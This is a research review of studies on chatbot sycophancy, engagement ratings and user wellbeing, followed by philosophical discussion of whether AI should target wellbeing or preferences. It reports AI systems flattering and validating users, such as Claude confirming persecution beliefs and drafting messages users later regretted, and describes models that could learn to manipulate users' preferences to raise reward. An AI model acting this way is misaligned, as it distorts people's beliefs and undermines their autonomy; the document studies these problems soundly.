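An experiment by Hall and Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, included an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng's human experiments lacked. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes the experiment. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behavior.

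People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought, so commercial models may be near the agreeable end of the range without special instruction.

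Unlike the Harvard physics students, Hall and Hart's participants apparently noticed the benefit of being challenged, yet they liked the challenging chatbot less. The wording of the question could therefore matter as much as its timing, because a developer would have favored the challenging chatbot after asking "Did you learn something?" but the validating one after asking "Did you like it?"

People also want different things from chatbots when they think about them in general than when they rate a particular answer. In a survey described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, respondents said they would like chatbots to challenge and correct them more. Social media users have a similar conflict between what they want on reflection and what they want on impulse.

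The experiment covered only relationship problems and a single conversation. As Lee notes, it measured signs of engagement with the problem and did not establish that anyone made a better decision. A chatbot that objected to everything would also be useless. Over several months, people might come to trust one that raised good objections.

Changing the default seems technically easier than persuading people to like the new default. Lee also reports a study at Georgia Tech in which eight models held 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of answers affirming a delusion by 74%. No real patients took part, so the benefit to people is unknown.

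### Approval and disempowerment in Claude conversations

Volunteers in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they discuss problems they were asked to raise. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's 2023 study, later studied ordinary use with McCain and other colleagues. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025.

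They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose somebody is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower them by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, by pressuring them into ranking economic growth above nature when they care more about nature, or by writing a public comment for them that misrepresents their position. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or to live by their values, so relying on GPS instead of the stars would not be disempowering.

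A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did later, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. An AI classifier removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's.

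Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Examples include Claude confirming a delusion or inventing information. Severe cases of users handing over their moral judgment or their decisions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers consider 100 million conversations a day a cautious figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations a day.

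Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations that a program cannot check. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, the largest category of use.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, well ahead of outright invention. In some conversations, users described ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as proof that somebody was persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it labeled a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, or wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged. Users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts, accepted them and returned for more.

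The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it does not simply reflect people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships than when they ask for code.

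In the few conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own. These users often expressed regret. Some came back after sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of them never noticed that the belief was false, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

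Because of this difference, a later rating can correct an early one when the user has since learned that the advice was bad, as with a message that ended a relationship, but not when the user still believes in the conspiracy. That user may be even more grateful a month later.

The comparison has weaknesses as evidence of what users prefer. It covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and they may differ from other users. For example, the share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had begun to leave ratings. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who already trust Claude may both hand over more decisions and give more thumbs-ups,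 in which case they would not be rewarding the delegation itself. The researchers add that some people may want to defer to somebody else, and doing so isn't always a mistake.

Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a language model. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into a disempowering answer and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, was then used to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. The share of selected answers that were disempowering changed little as the sets grew.

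The reward model was therefore less favorable to such answers than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because its training covered honesty and harm as well as what people liked. But it failed to select against them, even though other answers were often available. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classed two answers with identical advice differently because one added "but you know best". If the result holds for real conversations, more optimization against this reward model would leave the problem roughly unchanged. Adding a separate reward for thumbs-up, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could then be enough to make it worse.

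## What happens to users' wellbeing over weeks of chatbot use?

Since 2025, several research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and surveyed them again days or weeks later. The effects on wellbeing were mostly close to zero. The trials found clearer effects on what people came to want from chatbots and from other people.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

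Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model, in their sense, jokes, expresses emotions, claims experiences of its own and tells the user personal things about itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the activations:

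steered activation = original activation + s × steering vector

The model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, behaves as usual at s = 0, is warmest at s = 1, and is cold and formal at s = −1. Written instructions could have produced similar behavior, but steering let the researchers change it in even steps and made it harder for participants to override in conversation. In a check with 297 people, the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as s rose, and they stayed coherent.

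In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also decided whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and took the final survey a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (s above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (s below 0) in the four-week trial:

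| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Separation distress, or sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

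The two health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The margin of error for emotional health is only −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out any sizable average effect on it.

The engagingness ratings are averages over the month. During that time, the relationship-seeking models' lead shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Participants gradually found these models less engaging, with ratings falling by 0.17 points per session, and the colder models more engaging, with ratings rising by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change.

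Developers typically collect preferences in single conversations, when the friendlier models' advantage is largest. Kirk and colleagues therefore conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. Participants still found these models more engaging at the end, but by a smaller margin, and the size of the margin affects fine-tuning. If these points served directly as the reward, a lead of 11 instead of 4 would have the same effect on the model as dividing β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, by 2.75.

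A developer could correct this error by asking for ratings again in the fourth week, but those ratings would still favor the friendlier models, which did not measurably improve participants' health.

The results also partly resemble the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge and Robinson described. Kirk and colleagues used separation distress as a sign of wanting, and ratings of engagingness and likeability as signs of liking. Over the month, wanting and liking both rose in 45% of participants, but 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this second pattern. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11.

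This is weak evidence of clinical dependence. It shows only the direction of two trends over a month, and separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Still, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Relationship-seeking models increased the wish for AI companionship in the four-week trial, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on that wish a month later.

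Engagingness and participants' attachment to the model both peaked at a warmth setting of about s = 0.5 and were lower at s = 1. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28. Training such a model for immediate appeal would therefore probably also move it towards the level of warmth at which users become most attached.

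People assigned to emotional topics at first liked the model 3.9 points more than people who discussed politics, but over the month they rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Their emotional health was also 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end. In this comparison, the group with worse emotional health had found the model less helpful, even though it had liked the model more at first. That is some reason to ask users whether an answer helped instead of whether they liked it. The emotional conversations may not have done direct harm, because those participants ended the month about as well as people who had talked to the model only once, while people who discussed politics ended it slightly better. But participants weren't randomly assigned to one conversation or to four weeks.

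### Three weeks of agreement

A warm model can still disagree with its user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. Three of the studies were short and compared what people want from chatbots with what they want from friends and family. Participants said they looked to friends and family more than to AI for understanding and validation. But after one conversation about a personal problem, they reported getting more of both from a sycophantic model than from a neutral one. They also expected that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take more effort.

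The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Depending on their group, they had four conversations a week with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or they used no chatbot. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm. The neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, had no equivalent in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on single conversations.

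Participants who talked to the sycophantic model rated their sessions as more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, this gap in willingness was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller than in the neutral group.

Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged everyone else. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only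 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how understood people felt. The question about social satisfaction was also exploratory, although the researchers had announced it in advance. The group without a chatbot didn't take the weekly surveys that included this question, so the result could partly reflect a benefit of the neutral model. Users of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging models did not differ in general mood or emotional wellbeing.

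Waiting three weeks to collect ratings would not have exposed this problem, because a developer would still have chosen the sycophantic model. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of a friendly model faded within weeks, but the sycophantic model kept its lead in perceived helpfulness and increased its lead in making people feel understood.

Many users would also choose the sycophantic model for themselves. In the fifth study, 500 other people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabelled models and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic model won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their chosen model gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality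 is therefore unlikely to remove sycophancy, although these participants chose after three exchanges and could not know what three weeks of use would be like.

### Advice that people followed

If people act on a chatbot's advice, it may improve their lives outside the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with 2,302 UK adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and a control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% returned for a second survey two to three weeks later.

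By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, which also received suggestions, 59.5% said the same. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, which was within the margin of error. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, whether the advice was about a personal issue or a hobby. Those who followed it may simply have been more willing to change something in their lives, or more inclined to report good results.

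The follow-up also asked participants whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. Their answers did not differ between personal advice and talk about hobbies, which matches the questionnaire results.

The trial tested a mild case, in which people who were mostly not in crisis each had one conversation and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. Because no group went without a chatbot, the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

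### Voice, daily use and personalization

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

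The differences between the groups were small. At equal daily use, people who spoke to the chatbot were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent. But voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, so a comparison at equal use leaves out part of its effect. Discussing personal topics made people 0.03 points lonelier than free conversation did, but less dependent.

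The best-known finding of this trial is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use, so people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Still, the finding is evidence against using time spent as a measure of benefit, because the heaviest users were not doing best.

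In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of personalization (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships with other people for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user. Personalization did not affect how close people felt to the chatbot or how useful they found it, and both rose from day to day in all three groups.

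If a chatbot seems more useful simply because people are used to it, a rating from the fifth day will be higher than one from the first even if the answers are no better. A developer would therefore need to compare models after the same length of use, as Kirk and colleagues did.

After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those who used the version with no information, or the version with memory, also became less comfortable asking people. The group with questionnaire profiles did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. The trial had no general measure of wellbeing and no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether these changes were bad for anyone.

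### Evidence that chatbots help

Experiments that compare a chatbot with something other than a chatbot have produced more favorable results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) reports that talking to an AI companion, an app that simulates a partner or friend, reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of the paper's experiments, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. People also underestimated how much it would help them, so a forecast can miss a chatbot's benefits as well as its harms.

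*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on these apps, describes the relief as temporary and attributes it mainly to feeling heard. It also cites an experiment in which texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Participants had briefly met their human partners in person beforehand, which may have given those partners an advantage.

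These benefits are compatible with the weak results of the longer trials. Kirk, Luettgau, Fang and their colleagues mainly compared one kind of chatbot use with another, so a benefit common to all kinds would not appear in their results. But in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano compared chatbot use with word games and found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. They assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either the games or Replika, a popular companion app. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomly assign this perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

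Chatbots designed to support mental health may do better than general ones. The review describes a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who did not. Researchers have also tested specialized products against depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but Luettgau and colleagues report no consensus yet on whether these products work in the long term. A good result for such a product would show that conversation with a machine can improve wellbeing, but not that a general chatbot trained on ratings does so.

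### Companion users outside experiments

Surveys of people who already use AI companions report less favorable results. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, asked users of character chatbots whether they mainly wanted help with tasks, entertainment or a relationship. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with small social networks who sought emotional support from a companion had lower wellbeing.

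This is a correlation with several possible explanations. Companions may make isolated people feel worse, or people who already feel bad may seek out companions. The headline's "may worsen" allows for the first explanation, but the survey cannot rule out the second.

Following the same people over time helps to establish whether chatbot use or a change in wellbeing came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that use predicted greater loneliness later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. Even when a study follows people over time, something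 else, such as a divorce or a long illness, could cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

The experiments and the surveys may disagree partly because they cover different people. A trial participant who talks to an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day and then stops differs from someone who chose a companion chatbot and confides in it every night. Researchers can't ethically assign lonely people to months of heavy use, so the evidence about the users most at risk will probably remain correlational.

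### Help now and ability later

Wellbeing questionnaires would probably not detect a gradual loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a loss in three short experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked on fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems.

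In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and weak students could pass that cutoff with the assistant's help. A second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, based exclusions on a test taken beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77% but remained significant. In the reading experiment, the scores were 76% versus 89%, and people who had used the assistant also skipped more questions (8% versus 1%), which Liu and colleagues interpret as giving up sooner.

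Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without an assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The simplest explanation for the overall result is that the control group had more practice. Liu and colleagues also propose that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder.

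Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger effect among 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library called Trio. The half who had help from GPT-4o scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards, and were not significantly faster at the task. The seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, compared with 39% for the four who let it write all their code, but these groups are far too small to give reliable estimates.

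The programmers without AI also felt they had learned more, while both groups reported high enjoyment. The programmers' impressions of learning matched the quiz, unlike the Harvard physics students' impressions. As in Hall and Hart's chatbot experiment, a developer would have found out more by asking about learning than by asking about enjoyment.

Both studies tested people almost immediately, so neither shows a lasting loss. Liu and colleagues cite two other relevant trials. In one, high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. In the other, undergraduates retained less after doing coursework with AI.

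How a lost skill affects someone's wellbeing depends on whether they needed or valued it. A person who wants a single spreadsheet formula may lose nothing by not understanding it. But a student with an exam next week, or a programmer who will have to find errors in AI-written code, misses out on something they were trying to gain.

### Ratings and later outcomes in the same people

Three of the weeks-long trials (Kirk et al., Ibrahim et al. and Luettgau et al.) collected both conversation ratings and later measures of wellbeing from the same people. They come closest to testing the covariance condition, under which training on ratings helps users only if higher-rated answers also tend to do them more good.

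To test whether highly rated answers make users happier, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and compare their wellbeing. The groups are alike on average, and only the answers differ. Checking whether people who gave high ratings were happier a month later is less informative, because cheerful people may rate everything highly.

Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models earned higher ratings for engagingness and likeability but left users' emotional and social health unchanged, so the covariance between ratings and these health outcomes across model versions was about zero. More training towards warmth could have raised ratings and attachment without improving users' health. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the covariance was also about zero for emotional wellbeing, but it was negative for satisfaction with social life. Luettgau and colleagues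 used ratings mainly to predict who would follow the chatbot's advice. People's stated intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether they did, but their rating of its value to them did not detectably improve the prediction.

These results cover warmth and agreement, two traits that researchers had reason to suspect. Improving other traits, such as accuracy and clarity, could raise both ratings and wellbeing. All three trials used Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, which were old models by late 2026. None of the trials directly tested the effect of training on ratings by assigning people to models trained more or less strongly on them.

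## Should an AI system aim at a user's wellbeing rather than at what the user prefers?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked the friendlier chatbots more but were no healthier emotionally or socially at the end of the month. Whether the friendliness did them any good depends on what wellbeing is. Some philosophers would count a month of more enjoyable conversations as a small benefit in itself, while others would say it depends on what the conversations led to.

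### Three accounts of wellbeing

Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive classification. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is actually getting what one wants. According to objective list theories, some things are good for a person for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives knowledge and friendship as examples.

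Suppose a man gives a chatbot his late mother's letters and asks whether she forgave him for an old quarrel. The letters suggest she didn't, but the chatbot tells him she did. He never learns the truth, and he feels better for the rest of his life.

Hedonism implies that the lie made him better off. On a desire theory, the lie did not fulfill his wish that his mother had forgiven him, and it frustrated his wish to know whether she had. It benefited him only if what he wanted was comfort. On an objective list theory that includes both pleasure and knowledge, he gained pleasure and lost knowledge, so whether he was better off depends on how much each counts.

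The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point with an imaginary machine that would give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, without them knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, and many readers agree. Hedonists can reply that people enjoy life more when they care about things other than their own pleasure, so aversion to the machine may be a useful habit rather than an insight into what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this dispute as unresolved.

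The three accounts of wellbeing agree about most conversations. An answer that helps someone find a job, for example, will usually please them, give them what they want, and improve their life by any sensible list of what makes a life go well. The accounts disagree about comforting lies, and a developer who rewards good mood in those cases has adopted the hedonist account, perhaps without realizing it.

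### What a person would want if they knew more

The simplest desire theories of wellbeing, which seem to support preference-based fine-tuning, have implausible results. If only present desires count, a furious teenager who wants to shoot himself to punish his mother is better off doing so. If the total of satisfied desires over a lifetime counts, people benefit from Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning that the next free dose satisfies. By that standard, a chatbot could improve a user's life by creating a nightly urge to talk to it.

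Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole resolves the drug example, because most people would rather not be addicts. It doesn't resolve the case of an orphan who has grown up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what other lives are like. Many philosophers therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. *Beyond Preferences*, discussed below, uses a similar idea that also covers what people would come to want after reflection.

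Aiming at the user's informed preferences is a middle position between preferences and wellbeing. The user remains the authority on what is good for them, but preferences that result from ignorance or haste don't count. The man with the letters might press the thumbs-up, but he would probably prefer the truth if he were informed. A hard case for this position is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some people accept that counting grass is the best life for her, and others conclude that something besides her desires must matter.

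### The argument for changing the target

The case for training on wellbeing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistant should benefit its user.
2. Ratings sometimes fail to track that benefit.
3. A better indicator of benefit can be had.
4. So developers should train on the better indicator.

Anderson and colleagues support the first premise by comparing assistants with the people we trust to help us. A good therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a good parent doesn't give a child candy every time they ask. The therapist is the better comparison, since an adult chooses a therapist and can leave. The premise is plausible for advice, but an assistant's whole job can't be to benefit the user, because people also ask for help with things they do for others, such as planning a friend's birthday.

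Good evidence supports the second premise, especially for flattery and agreement. But the premise is only that ratings sometimes fail, so it supports a change only in the conversations where they do. Anderson and colleagues accordingly limit their proposal to emotional support and life guidance.

The third premise is the weakest. A direct measure of how people feel is one candidate for a better indicator. Kahneman and Sugden explored this for public policy because it might avoid the errors people make when they forecast their feelings. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), Bernheim objects that nobody can measure an inner state directly, only what people report about it. Reports also depend on when people give them. A person may judge the same life differently at 25 and at 50, and no single question can establish which perspective counts.

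The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the better indicator remains better once a model is trained to raise it. Ratings that correlate well with welfare before training can stop doing so afterwards, and the same could happen to a wellbeing score. A developer might therefore judge a model by its users' wellbeing but train it on something else.

### Can anyone recover "true" preferences?

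The other candidate for a better indicator is the user's informed preference, which a developer would have to infer from what the user says and does. Behavioral economists have tried something similar by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge", say their policies make people better off "as judged by themselves".

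*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that there is often no underlying rational preference to reconstruct. In one experiment it discusses, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but that doesn't show whether the first figure is too low or the second too high.

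They also imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Joe has a double, SuperReasoner, with the same feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If those facts don't determine which is better for him, he can follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

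A user who wants comfort at midnight and candor the next morning may be in Joe's position. Either preference could be distorted, the first by tiredness and the second by distance from the problem. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. When two energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more has clearly made a mistake. For chatbots, the equivalent cases are false facts and broken code, so informed preferences are easiest to infer where a developer could just check the answer.

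In *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), Beck disputes this critique, arguing that preference purification does not require a perfectly rational agent inside the person if it is understood in terms of structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes. That makes the project easier to understand, but two opposite preferences can each cohere with everything else a person believes and wants.

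Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without true preferences altogether. They define welfare by choice itself and distinguish the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or the way somebody presents the options. Their rule, slightly simplified, is:

x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available

The rule takes into account choices made under all relevant conditions. Suppose a user can choose a comforting, candid or insulting reply, and picks comfort at night and candor in the morning. The rule ranks both above the insult, which the user never chooses, but it doesn't rank comfort against candor. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings are never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

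To say more, a developer has to exclude some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for example when the person was confused or manipulated, but they admit that choices alone can't settle the harder cases. Some people would trust only the morning choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust only the night choice because the user then feels what the reply is worth. The rule also protects the man with the letters only if the developer discards choices he made while believing a lie.

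### Autonomy and the power to define the good

These difficulties are one reason to leave the decision to the user. Another is autonomy, which the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch define as a person's control over their own evaluations and choices. They contrast rational persuasion, which respects that control, with "shaping", which exploits flaws in people's decision-making, even for their own good. For example, an assistant uses rational persuasion when it explains why a loan looks too expensive, but it shapes the user's choice if it mentions the loan last because people rarely read that far.

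A supporter of wellbeing can accept all of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, autonomy can be on the list of objective goods, and believing that something is good for people doesn't by itself justify interfering in their lives. The difficulty arises in training, because a model rewarded for an outcome learns whatever behavior produces it. If burying the loan protects users better than explaining it, training will favor burying it. A wellbeing target therefore needs separate limits on how the model may influence people.

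Aiming at wellbeing also requires someone to define it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that trying to build a single AI that serves all of humanity's preferences would more likely produce a "tyranny of creator values". An AI built to serve the good life would leave even more room for its creators' values, because they would also decide what a good life contains. A religious user and a secular developer, for example, may disagree about whether leaving a strict community is progress.

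Developers who train on preferences still have power over what the model treats as good, since they choose the raters, write their instructions and decide how to combine their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority view will cause harm. But users can at least give a bad rating to an answer they dislike, whereas they have no comparable way to contest a company's definition of a good life.

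### When the system changes what the user wants

Deferring to users is less of a safeguard if the system influences what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to change her diet. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

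To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the user's state of mind. If θ(t) is that state at time t and a(t) is what the system does, one natural target is

total reward = Σ R(a(t), judged by θ(t))

In their simplest example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, and the first exposure makes him a believer. He dislikes that exposure, which scores −100, but welcomes every later one, each of which scores +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so over three or more steps the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. The same scores could describe a student who hates the first lesson and later loves the subject, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. That requires a judgment about which influences are legitimate.

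Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find faults in all of them. Four illustrate the range:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to please, as with Bob |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system is free to change the user |
| The user's at the start | The user can't have a change of heart, even for good reasons |
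| Every version of the user the system could produce | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

Aiming at the third target can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that aimed at his original ambition would keep encouraging him long after he came to regret becoming one.

Under the fourth target, the system may influence a user only if every possible version of that user would find the result at least as good as having no system. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this target requires unanimity and leaves conflicts unresolved. Teaching a willing student to read would probably meet this requirement. Advice to leave a marriage might not, because the version of the user who stays and the version who leaves may each be glad of their choice.

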